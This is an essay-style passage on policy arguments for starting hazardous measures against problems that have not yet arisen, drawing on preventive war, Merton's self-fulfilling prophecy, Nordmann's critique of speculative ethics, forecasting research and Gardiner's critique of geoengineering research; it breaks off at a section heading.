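# Risky responses to problems that have not yet arisen, in policy on transformative technologies

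## What is being argued when a future problem is used to justify a dangerous measure now?

Governments routinely prepare for harms that have not happened. They store grain, raise sea walls and train fire crews, and few people object, because a needless precaution usually just wastes money. But some preparations are themselves dangerous. Planners have forecast a grave harm, concluded that only a hazardous measure would counter it, and started on that measure before anyone could know whether the harm would come. This happened with nuclear weapons, and it has happened again in the areas now under dispute: cooling the climate artificially, making dangerous viruses for study and building very powerful artificial intelligence. An anticipated problem is a harm that someone has forecast but that has not occurred and may never occur. A risky response is a measure against an anticipated problem that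 could itself do grave harm.

The bare argument for a risky response has four steps:

1. A grave problem may arise.
2. If it does, only measure R will meet it.
3. R takes a long time to prepare.
4. So work on R must begin now.

In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner criticizes a longer, nine-step version of this argument. In that version, the problem is catastrophic climate change and the measure is spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight.

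An invented case illustrates the short form. Two countries share a river. The downstream country grows nearly all its food with river water, and its planners notice that the upstream country could one day build a dam and keep the water, though nobody there has proposed one. The planners reason that if the dam were ever built, pleading would achieve nothing, and only rockets able to break it would give their country any leverage. The rockets would take fifteen years to develop, so the planners conclude that the programme has to start this year.

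Each step sounds modest, and step 1 requires only a possibility. But the conclusion depends on two assumptions that the planners have not stated. One is that a dam is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to justify having the rockets. The other is that building rockets does not change the chance of a dam.

Critics challenge both. They argue first that the problem may never arise. If the upstream country has no use for a dam, its neighbour will have lived for years with the dangers of an arsenal (accidents, theft, a launch by a nervous officer) for no benefit. They also argue that R may cause the problem. The upstream government may hear about the rockets, decide that its neighbour is hostile, and build a dam to have something to bargain with. Gardiner makes both points against the case for geoengineering research. He asks how likely the supposed emergency is, and he objects that supporters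 treat the research as having no influence on that likelihood, when many people fear it would weaken the effort to cut emissions.

A defender of the rockets can reasonably answer that once surveyors appear in the upstream gorge, there will be far less than fifteen years left. If a measure takes long enough to prepare, requiring proof of the problem before starting amounts to deciding against the measure.

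### What else could be done early

The downstream country could use the fifteen years for things other than rockets. It could try to remove the cause, for example with a treaty that guarantees the flow of water in return for cheap grain. It could prepare to cope by digging deep wells and planting crops that need less water. Or it could strike first and blow up the cement works that might one day supply a dam.

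Gardiner uses a child and a pond to illustrate why these options matter. If a small child is drowning and a passer-by can simply reach down and pull him out, it would be odd to stop and ask how he got there. But someone who only foresees that a child might fall in can put a low wall round the pond. For the climate, Gardiner's equivalent of the wall is a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap. He also lists ways to help people through a catastrophe if one happens, such as a reserve of solar panels for emergency use and an international programme for refugees. None of these requires altering the stratosphere. If even one of them would be enough, step 2 is false, because R is not the only measure.

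The rockets are hard to classify this way. They are a way of coping if they are kept in their sheds for use only if a dam appears, but a first strike if they are fired at the cement works next spring. The neighbour sees the same rockets in both cases and has to guess which use is planned.

Wells and rockets also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. If the dam never comes, the country with wells has spent money it could have spent on schools. That loss is real (Gardiner makes the same complaint about research budgets, where each project displaces another), but it is limited, and ordinary budgeting can deal with it. The country with rockets may have lost a city to an accident or provoked a war. The dispute is over measures whose failure, or mere existence, could do harm on the scale of the problem they are meant to address. Hardly anyone disputes that cheap, harmless precautions against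 unlikely disasters can be worth having.

A project that at first only costs money, such as a desk study of rocket engines, can become dangerous as it goes on. Gardiner warns of institutional momentum, the tendency of big projects to get finished once they have started. This happens partly because people want to justify what they have already spent, and partly because the work creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. So a planner who approves only the harmless opening stage may also be making the dangerous later stages more likely.

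### Preventive and pre-emptive action

The oldest and most careful version of this debate is about war. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish pre-emptive action, against an attack about to begin, from preventive action, against a threat that may grow later. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, calls a war pre-emptive if the attacker reasonably perceives that an enemy attack is imminent, and preventive if the attacker reasonably believes that the enemy will attack at some indefinite or more distant time.

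International law treats imminent and more distant threats very differently. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), a panel appointed by the Secretary-General wrote that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the action is proportionate. Its example of a harder case, where the threat is not imminent, was a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel set out the case for acting earlier, which is that some harms are too great to risk letting them become imminent, and that early action may do less damage, for instance by avoiding a nuclear exchange. It concluded that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, there would by definition still be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel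 rejected preventive action by states on their own authority because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

The panel's point about time is close to Gardiner's point about the pond. When the harm is not imminent, other options remain open, and anyone who proposes the dangerous one has to explain why the others are inadequate. Step 3 of the argument is an attempt at that explanation. On this view, the dam may be decades away, but work on the rockets must start today at the latest, so the decision is urgent even though the harm is not imminent.

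Some philosophers doubt that nearness in time is what matters. Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that the real difference between the two is how certain the coming wrong is. Dipert's own example supports this view. A neighbour who has attacked your family before has sworn to do it again, and no police will help. You learn that he has taken delivery of a mortar, against which you have no defence. You know that he will use it, but not whether he will do so tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may strike first if your belief is well enough founded, and that a state could be in the same position, though he concedes that such cases are rare. The example is persuasive largely because it stipulates a past attack, an oath, a delivered weapon and no police. The downstream planners have none of these grounds, only a neighbour who could dam the river.

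Much of the case for acting alone and early also rests on doubt that there is an international body that can investigate threats and enforce its judgments. An author writing for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, imagined a world with such a body. Preventive war would be plainly illegitimate there, since a worried state could refer the matter to that body.

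### Why new technologies make it harder

A transformative technology is one that could change how whole societies live, or whether they survive. When the anticipated problem or the proposed response involves such a technology, three difficulties arise at the same time.

Forecasts of what a future technology will do rest on theory, analogy and judgement, because there are no past cases to count, as there are when an insurer prices floods. David Collingridge, who wrote on the control of technology around 1980, made this problem the first half of a well-known dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The second half is that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and costly. His example was the car, whose makers could easily have altered its design in 1908,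 when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, traces the later loss of control to the groups that form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it.

Both sides can cite Collingridge. Defenders of early action will repeat step 3, that waiting for knowledge means losing control. Critics will object that early action is taken in ignorance, and can add that R is often a new technology too, with effects nobody has foreseen and, before long, supporters who want it to continue.

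Irreversibility is also a reason to start early if the anticipated problem would be permanent, and a reason to hold off if the damage from R would be. Both may be true in the cases people argue about most. Closing a laboratory does not recover a virus that has escaped from it, and knowledge is nearly as hard to take back. Gardiner asks what would stop a rogue scientist or government from using geoengineering results that anyone can read in a library.

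The remaining difficulty is that preparing against a rival can increase the threat, whereas building a sea wall does not make storms stronger. A foreign government that learns of a secret weapons programme may well start one of its own.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932 with plenty of funds it could pay out quickly. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Worried depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues grow, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. The rumour was false when it started, but it became true because enough people believed it and acted on it. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on its orbit.

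A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false when people first hold it and that leads them to act so that it comes true. The belief has to be false at first. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been an accurate warning, and the run would only have exposed the insolvency a little sooner. In another of Merton's examples, officials in two countries come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's supposedly offensive moves with defensive ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. Nearly the same belief makes a war preventive under a definition the American Department of Defense has used, which is a war begun in the belief that conflict, though not imminent, is inevitable, and that delay would add to the risk.

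Merton argues that self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to escape because the outcome seems to prove the prophet right. The prophet can point to the failed bank, or to the war, as proof that he was right from the start, which Merton calls a "reign of error". Merton could be sure that the bank in his example was sound only because he had made it up. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the idea, notes that the bank run is a fictitious parable. Someone studying a real arms race cannot decide by assumption what the other side would have done if left alone.

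It is sometimes possible to test whether a belief produced the facts that seem to support it. White trade unionists in Merton's day kept black workers out of their unions, arguing that black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that exclusion had left those workers with few other jobs to take, and that black strikebreaking had almost vanished in the industries where unions had since admitted them. This is a good test, but it requires many industries, some that changed course and some that did not. Planners who face a single rival and a single new weapon will rarely have such comparisons.

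In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. This case matters to defenders of early action. If the rockets deter the upstream country from building the dam, critics will say that the danger was imaginary, because to an outsider a threat that the response averted looks much like one that never existed.

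### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about past cases tend to shift between three questions: whether the forecast was reasonable when the planners made it, whether it came true, and whether the response was justified.

Dipert's work on war helps with the first two because it separates what is true from what a government has good reason to believe. He lists four conditions that would together permit a preventive attack: the threat to the nation's existence is substantial, the enemy will eventually attack, that attack will be unjustified, and waiting for it would seriously increase the risk. He also requires the government's belief in each condition to be strongly and objectively justified. He holds that these justified beliefs are enough for judging the decision, but that the act itself is justifiable only if the four conditions are actually met as well.

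So a reasonable forecast can turn out to be false. If the upstream country had ordered dam-building equipment for some other purpose, its neighbour might have had good reason to expect a dam that was never built. A groundless forecast can also come true, by luck or because the response to it led to the dam, and in that case the dam is not evidence that the planners judged well.

Even a reasonable and correct forecast does not by itself justify the response. The United Nations panel listed seriousness of threat as one of five tests that the Security Council should apply before authorising force. The others include whether every non-military option has been properly examined, and whether acting is likely to have worse consequences than not acting. Planners who had good grounds for expecting the dam, and were right about it, would still have to explain why they never offered the treaty.

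## How does a mere possibility turn into a demand for action?

The planners on the river began by saying that their neighbour might build a dam, and ended by saying that the rocket programme had to start this year. *If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, examines how arguments get from "might" to "must" in the debate about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) and its supposed power to remake human bodies and minds. He kept finding sentences whose first half suggests that a technology is possible and whose second half names a consequence that needs attention at once. In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present", because readers who reach the second half tend to forget that the first was only a supposition.

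### Foreshortening the conditional

Immortality is Nordmann's clearest example of what he calls foreshortening the conditional. He doesn't object to saying that if people were ever able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. That question can interest people who don't believe in such a treatment. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. Dropping the words "if people were ever able to" makes the treatment seem as good as available. The accusation also shifts from someone who refuses to share a working treatment to someone who doubts a research programme. It then seems to follow that everyone must support the research, however remote its chance of success.

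He does not attribute the murder accusation to anyone. The closest he comes is a quotation from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death with medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. De Grey's claim is much milder than an accusation of murder, so the example shows where this reasoning can lead but is poor evidence that people were reasoning this way.

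Foreshortening also skips a stage of inquiry. "If current warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" has the same grammar as the immortality sentence, but Nordmann does not object to it. People who heard it asked whether the warming trend was real and whether anything could stop it. Those questions are about the past and present, and evidence can answer them. Nordmann notes that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. The planners could likewise ask whether their neighbour has surveyed the gorge, borrowed money or ordered cement. If they go straight to asking how best to destroy a dam, they have foreshortened the conditional.

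Extrapolation is one way a conditional claim comes to be treated as a prediction. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, which he puts at five letters a minute. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The minutes include no claim that it would, but Nordmann thinks readers assume so because they have in mind Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips.

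Two measurements provide very little basis for a forecast. Patients would manage about 22 letters a minute in 2020 if the speed rose by the same amount every year, but about 180,000 if it kept multiplying by twenty every four years. Natural speech is in between, at several hundred letters a minute, so the forecast depended almost entirely on a growth curve that nobody had specified.

Someone can also drop the "if" by shifting the burden of proof. Nordmann's example is the philosopher of future technologies Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption that could well be false, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that people who want the public to worry about something, such as the climate, normally have to produce evidence, and that Bostrom was asking the doubters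 to produce it. This seems harsh, because Bostrom only asks readers to consider a possibility in the passage Nordmann quotes. The objection is much stronger against someone who wants rockets built because of a mere possibility.

### What else the attention could have gone to

Nordmann's second complaint is that attention is limited. He developed it with Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). They were responding to the editors of a book on nanotechnology ethics, who thought it better to raise some irrelevant concerns than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that the editors had left out the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else people could have done with the same effort.

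Nordmann and Rip's main example is a brain implant that reads thoughts. Ethicists were busy with the privacy problems it would raise, although it depended on advances in linguistics, psychology and brain science that were coming slowly, if at all. Meanwhile, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Ethicists mostly overlooked this technique, though it can also alter moods and even personalities. They also neglected the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with one another. Nordmann and Rip wanted more discussion of what they called the "quality of promises", with someone holding forecasters to account for their claims.

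*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, drew a similar contrast. The United States was spending about $1.4 billion a year on its nanotechnology programme, while a tiny group worked on the nanomachines that excited legislators and novelists, using technical analysis and computer modelling.

Nordmann's third objection is that people cannot intelligibly imagine being something other than what they are, and so cannot judge a future of enhanced humans. Even if this is true of enhancement, it does not apply to most anticipated problems, because people can understand the harm involved, as the downstream planners understand a failed harvest.

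### When a bare possibility is enough

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) gives the name "mere possibility argument" to one that draws its conclusion only from the fact that an action *can* lead to some result. He does not think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says that it could be loaded. The visitor should put the pistol down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded.

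The visitor with the pistol loses nothing by putting it down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. That is possible, but the devices might also cure people whom existing treatments cannot, so there are possibilities to weigh on both sides.

Anyone can produce an unlimited number of arguments from mere possibility. Almost any action could set off a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, so that possibility is useless for choosing between actions. Hansson offers two tests for rejecting such arguments. One, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The hope that rockets would deter the building of a dam fails this test unless the planners can show that the rockets are more likely to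 deter it than to provoke it.

The test of alternative causes is to check whether the result is about as likely without the action. Supporters of nanotechnology said that it could make desalination cheap. Hansson answers that biotechnology might do so instead. He argues that the hope supports research in general, rather than nanotechnology in particular, unless someone can give a credible outline of a method.

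### The case for speculating anyway

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, because a small chance of an enormous loss may outweigh a large chance of a modest one. She also thought that keeping ethicists away from speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and held that people should work on whatever does the most good, whether or not it is current or likely.

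This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a danger merely because it is improbable, but it works less well when nobody can say how improbable the danger is. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that risk is usually defined as probability multiplied by impact, and that for emerging technologies the probability is often unknown. The planners could also accept all of Roache's argument and dig wells, because it gives no reason to prefer one kind of preparation over another.

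Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, made a different reply in 2010 and returned to it in *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (Grunwald 2012). There he concedes that Nordmann and Rip show convincingly how a string of ifs turns into an apparent certainty. He adds that there are often several ifs, as when harm might follow from using a product that someone might develop if research went a certain way. But he rejects their remedy because nobody knows in advance which worries will matter, and ethicists who confine themselves to today's pressing problems may be unprepared for tomorrow's.

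He also rejects the argument about opportunity costs, because it assumes that the total amount of ethical attention is fixed. Speculative visions of nanotechnology increased that total by attracting philosophers of mind, anthropologists and others who would not otherwise have worked on the subject. Attention may well grow this way among academics, but this is less obviously true of a cabinet, which has limited time and money in a given year.

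Grunwald lists several uses for exploring possible futures, none of which requires a prediction. It can prepare the concepts needed if the technology arrives and show which facts are missing. It can also reveal something about the present, as when the debate on human enhancement drew attention to doping in sport and everyday life. Sometimes it affects decisions made now. In the stem cell debate, people weighed the rights of embryos against cures that might or might not exist in ten or fifteen years. But he adds that the more speculative the future, the less it can guide action. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School similarly holds that idealized examples of technologies yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations.

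A later defence came from supporters of anticipatory governance, an approach in which scientists, officials and members of the public discuss possible futures while a technology is still taking shape. Nordmann had argued that responsible innovation can do without anticipation, which he took to mean preparedness based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, thinks this definition too narrow and distinguishes four ways of using a picture of the future:

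- Predictive: people treat the picture as a forecast and act on it, as when someone takes an umbrella because the forecast is for rain.
- Strategic: they treat it as a target to reach or avoid, and plan accordingly.
- Exploratory: they compare several plausible futures to see what alternatives are open.
- Critical-hermeneutic: they examine the picture itself, including the assumptions and political aims behind it.

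Urueña says that the founders of anticipatory governance explicitly rejected the predictive use, and that Nordmann's warnings are a reason to do more of the critical kind. The planners would benefit from some of that critical work, starting by asking who wrote the dam scenario and what its writers took for granted.

These replies successfully defend the study of unlikely futures, but they give much less support to a risky response. Grunwald and Urueña defend speculation largely by giving up the claim that it predicts the future, but a rocket programme needs some estimate of how likely the dam is. Roache defends preparation, but her argument depends on the preparation being worthwhile.

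### Why a detailed future seems likely

Certain habits of mind may help to explain why people miss the fault in arguments that Nordmann describes. People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, though this can never be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy and studied it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

One of their experiments used 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second group's estimate was more than three times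 as high, although its scenario required more to happen, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. The experiment shows that adding a plausible cause can raise an estimate that it ought to lower. It does not show that detail makes people expect a war, since both groups thought their scenario very unlikely.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. In another of their problems, respondents estimated how many men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. When asked for percentages, 65% made the error of giving the second group the higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did.

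Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes that easier. His participants imagined the result only once, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would grow or wear off for planners, who may work on a scenario for years.

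### Five steps at 80%

A simple precaution is to write out the steps of a scenario and multiply their probabilities. Suppose the planners' fear comes true only if the upstream government wants a dam, finds the money, builds it, uses it to withhold water, and withholds more than wells and stored grain can cover. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. The scenario will probably not happen, even though each step is likely.

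This calculation can also produce too low a figure. Each 80% has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget this. A government that wants a dam badly enough to pay for it is also more likely to finish it and to use it against its neighbour, so planners who estimate each step in isolation and then multiply will underestimate the chance that all the steps happen. In the extreme case, where the steps all happen together or not at all, the right answer is 80%.

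There may also be several routes to the same harm. The upstream country could divert the river through a canal, or pollute it. If a second, independent route also had a 33% chance, the chance of at least one of them would be about 55%. A sceptic can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 11%, but if the sceptic has merely split each original step in two, the new steps should have probabilities higher than 80%.

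Planners who estimate the danger by multiplying the probabilities of each step should do the same for their remedy, rather than assume it will work. The rockets help only if engineers finish them in time, they work, the neighbour believes the threat, and it backs down.

### How good are long-range forecasts?

The individual probabilities usually come from experts, and political experts have a poor forecasting record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the specialists did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from recent trends. Those who explained everything by one big idea did worst, particularly when they made long-range forecasts in their own field. This is a concern for any planning office built around a single scenario.

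In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They chose variables that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Long-range forecasts are therefore not all equally unreliable, and expertise seems to help in predicting who will acquire a weapon.

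Experts sometimes underestimate progress rather than err on the side of alarm or excitement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, found an example in its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* Recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggest that the report's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what a system can do outside the test, so these results are much weaker evidence about any particular danger than about the speed of technical progress.

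Brain implants, which the workshop had discussed, also advanced further than the most cautious extrapolation predicted. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported that a patient who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute through implanted electrodes. Three years after the date in the minutes, this was still well short of the speed of natural speech, but it was more than ten times the rate predicted by a straight line through the two early measurements.

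Planners therefore cannot correct for bias by discounting every startling forecast. Nordmann advises looking at present conditions, which can lead to different conclusions as those conditions change. In 2007 he gave human-level AI by 2050 as an example of an incredible future for which nobody had offered evidence. Someone following his advice today would start with what existing systems can do, and would have to take the possibility more seriously than he did.

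## Does a future choice between two evils justify preparing the lesser one today?

Nordmann did not object to warnings about global warming, because evidence could test them. Climate change therefore challenges the view that risky responses always rest on fantasy. Scientists have measured the warming and know its cause. Nobody yet knows whether it will become severe enough to justify dimming sunlight, or whether preparing to do so would make that happen sooner.

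The method people discuss most is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft, balloons or guns would put sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would form fine particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo released about 10 million tonnes of sulphur in June 1991, and the earth's surface was on average 0.5 °C cooler the following year. The particles stay up for only a year or two, so lasting cooling would require replacing them repeatedly. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic.

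### Crutzen's essay

Few climate scientists would publicly discuss reflecting sunlight to cool the planet until the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, took up the idea. SRM360, a website about such methods, describes the subject as on the fringes of climate research before his essay. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, Crutzen (2006) began by noting that sulphate particles near the ground contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year but also cool the planet, offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Cleaning the air would therefore save those lives but make the climate hotter. In one model, completely clean air added 0.8 °C of warming on most continents and 4 °C in the Arctic.

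Sulphur cools the planet far more efficiently in the stratosphere, because it stays there for a year or two rather than the week it lasts in the lower atmosphere. Crutzen estimated that 1 to 2 million tonnes a year would replace the cooling lost through cleaner air and cost $25–50 billion a year. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take nearly three times as much sulphur. He expected a whiter sky and some loss of ozone, though less than Pinatubo had caused.

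Crutzen called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way", but he thought the attempts so far had failed badly and called the hope of success "a pious wish". He asked for computer modelling of sulfur injections into the stratosphere first, then small tests in the atmosphere if the models looked good. He would support deployment only if the climate was warming fast and the advantages were proven. He also wrote that the possibility of using sulfur must not serve as an excuse for weak climate policy.

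### The nine steps

Gardiner reconstructs this reasoning as follows and calls it the arm-the-future argument:

1. Cutting global emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on it in the past fifteen years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect better in the near future.
4. Without very substantial progress soon, people may at some point, probably fifty years or more from now, face a choice between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering.
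5. Both are bad options.
6. Geoengineering is the less bad one.
7. So if people have to choose, they should choose geoengineering.
8. Unless serious research starts soon, they will not be able to choose it.
9. So the research needs to start now.

The conclusion concerns only research. Anyone making the argument accepts, in steps 1 and 5, most of what an environmentalist would say against geoengineering, which is why it appeals to people who dislike the technology. Steps 5 to 7 are a lesser-evil argument, which justifies a bad option on the ground that the only alternative is worse. The "may" in step 4 becomes a "need" by step 9, the same shift that Nordmann noticed in the debate on nanotechnology. Most of Gardiner's criticism concerns what must be true for this shift to be legitimate.

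### How likely is the emergency, and how soon?

He first objects that a policy does not become acceptable merely because someone can describe circumstances in which it would be less bad than one alternative. People also need to know how likely those circumstances are and whether they are the ones worth planning for.

The case for preparing now looks weak at first. According to BioEd Online's 2006 news report *Should we flood air with sulphur*, Crutzen thought that it would take 20 years of intensive international research to put the idea into effect. If the emergency was 50 years away, the research could have waited 30 years. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner cites, doubted that preparing so far ahead was worth much, since technology might change beyond recognition in the meantime.

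But fifty years may have been too long an estimate. Crutzen's examples of conditions that might call for deployment were warming of more than 2 °C and warming faster than 0.2 °C a decade. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) put human-caused warming at 0.27 °C a decade between 2015 and 2024. By the second condition, the emergency has already begun, and nobody has done the twenty years of intensive research. Few governments would call the present rate a catastrophe that justifies spraying, so the likelihood of the "emergency" depends a good deal on who defines it.

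Geoengineering may also not be the lesser evil. Injection could shift rainfall and cause drought in some regions, so it might harm some people while saving others. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, an essay on how states might use the technology, points out that most projections assume that whoever uses it is trying to stabilise the climate for everyone. A government might instead have military or commercial aims, or be working against another government's programme.

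These doubts count heavily against deployment but much less against research, because one obvious response to not knowing the side effects is to study them. Some scientists even support research because they expect it to show that every method is bad. Gardiner answers that this relies on new findings to restrain politicians who have not acted on the existing science.

### The rogue state

In *Research on global sun block needed now*, Keith, Parson and Morgan (2010) called for urgent research on reflecting sunlight, before a rogue state decided to act alone. Keith noted that the method could offset the century's expected warming at less than a hundredth of the cost of cutting emissions. In Space Daily's *Research On Global Sun Block Needed Now* (2010), he warned that the low price made it more likely that a single group would act alone, and that it invited "facile cheerleading" for relying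 exclusively on the method.

They proposed an international research budget that would grow a hundredfold by 2020. They feared that without it, individual countries would start their own tests, and Keith concluded that not doing research was riskier than doing it, according to Mongabay's *Scientists call for research on geoengineering scheme to block sunlight* (2010). A university press release, *Climate change experts argue for international geoengineering effort* (2010), adds that joint studies would help identify the least risky technologies and that countries should build international rules alongside the research.

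Gardiner's doubts about dates do not affect this argument. It requires only one government desperate or reckless enough to act within fifty years, not a worldwide catastrophe by then. Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, describes a plausible candidate: a small island state that has emitted very little and faces the loss of its territory to the sea. Its leaders might reasonably believe that acting to save their country is not reckless.

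The argument's weak point is that research might help such a state act rather than restrain it. An international programme could show the island's government that the side effects are worse than it thinks and give it a forum to press for something better. But the programme would also publish the best particle size and altitude. Both outcomes are plausible, so Hansson's test of alternative effects applies, and Keith and colleagues would have to show that restraint is more likely.

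Edward Parson and Keith later proposed a moratorium on large experiments, setting the threshold at a change of 0.01 watts per square metre in the earth's energy balance. By Crutzen's conversion, that is roughly 13,000 tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere, so tests below the threshold could still be substantial. A critic in Our World's *Geoengineering: Governance Before Research Please* objected that the threshold accounts only for physical effects. The critic argued that the history of genetic modification and stem cell research shows that a new technology's political and social risks matter too.

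### Does the research itself weaken emission cuts?

Gardiner's most damaging objection is that research might weaken emission cuts, because that would make the pessimism in step 3 self-fulfilling. Economists use the term moral hazard when protection against a harm makes people less careful to avoid it. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt made the point more bluntly to BioEd Online in 2006, saying that people who don't want to do anything about greenhouse gases seize on an idea like this.

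Researchers have tested part of this claim on members of the public. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) reports an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection offset more than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan and colleagues, 2015), a study of 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, found that reading about geoengineering made people of opposed political outlooks less divided over whether climate science was valid. This suggests that the subject can draw in people who distrust the usual remedies, though it does not measure their support for cutting emissions.

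Not all the results are reassuring. In an American experiment by Raimi and colleagues (*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, 2019), people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emissions cuts less. Support also fell among those who read that geoengineering would be disastrous. Describing it as a small part of the answer did less damage. A public research programme would probably not control which description reached most voters.

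All three experiments measured what individuals thought or did soon after reading a short text. Gardiner worries about how governments will act over several decades, and about companies that would profit from delay. A finance minister who hears that cooling the planet would cost a hundredth as much as replacing the coal plants is in a very different position from a German volunteer with some money to spend on offsets. The experiments make it less likely that merely knowing about geoengineering turns the public against emission cuts, but they barely test the political effect.

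By Gardiner's own figures, global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005, when nearly everybody thought geoengineering was a bad idea and hardly anyone was working on it. So governments did not need geoengineering research to neglect climate change. Such research could still have made the neglect worse, but it cannot explain the inertia that led Crutzen to propose it.

The effect could even be the opposite. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, cites work by Adrien Fabre and Gernot Wagner suggesting that the availability of risky geoengineering could make an ambitious agreement on emissions more likely. Countries with little to fear from warming may still fear that a desperate neighbour will resort to geoengineering, and may cut emissions so that the neighbour doesn't need it. Freiman thinks it is too early to say what effect the prospect of one country acting alone would have.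 Wagner has complained, in *Geoengineering: the Gamble*, that people usually raise moral hazard only against policies they already dislike. He may well be right about the critics' motives, but that would not show that moral hazard is absent.

### Other preparations, and a parody

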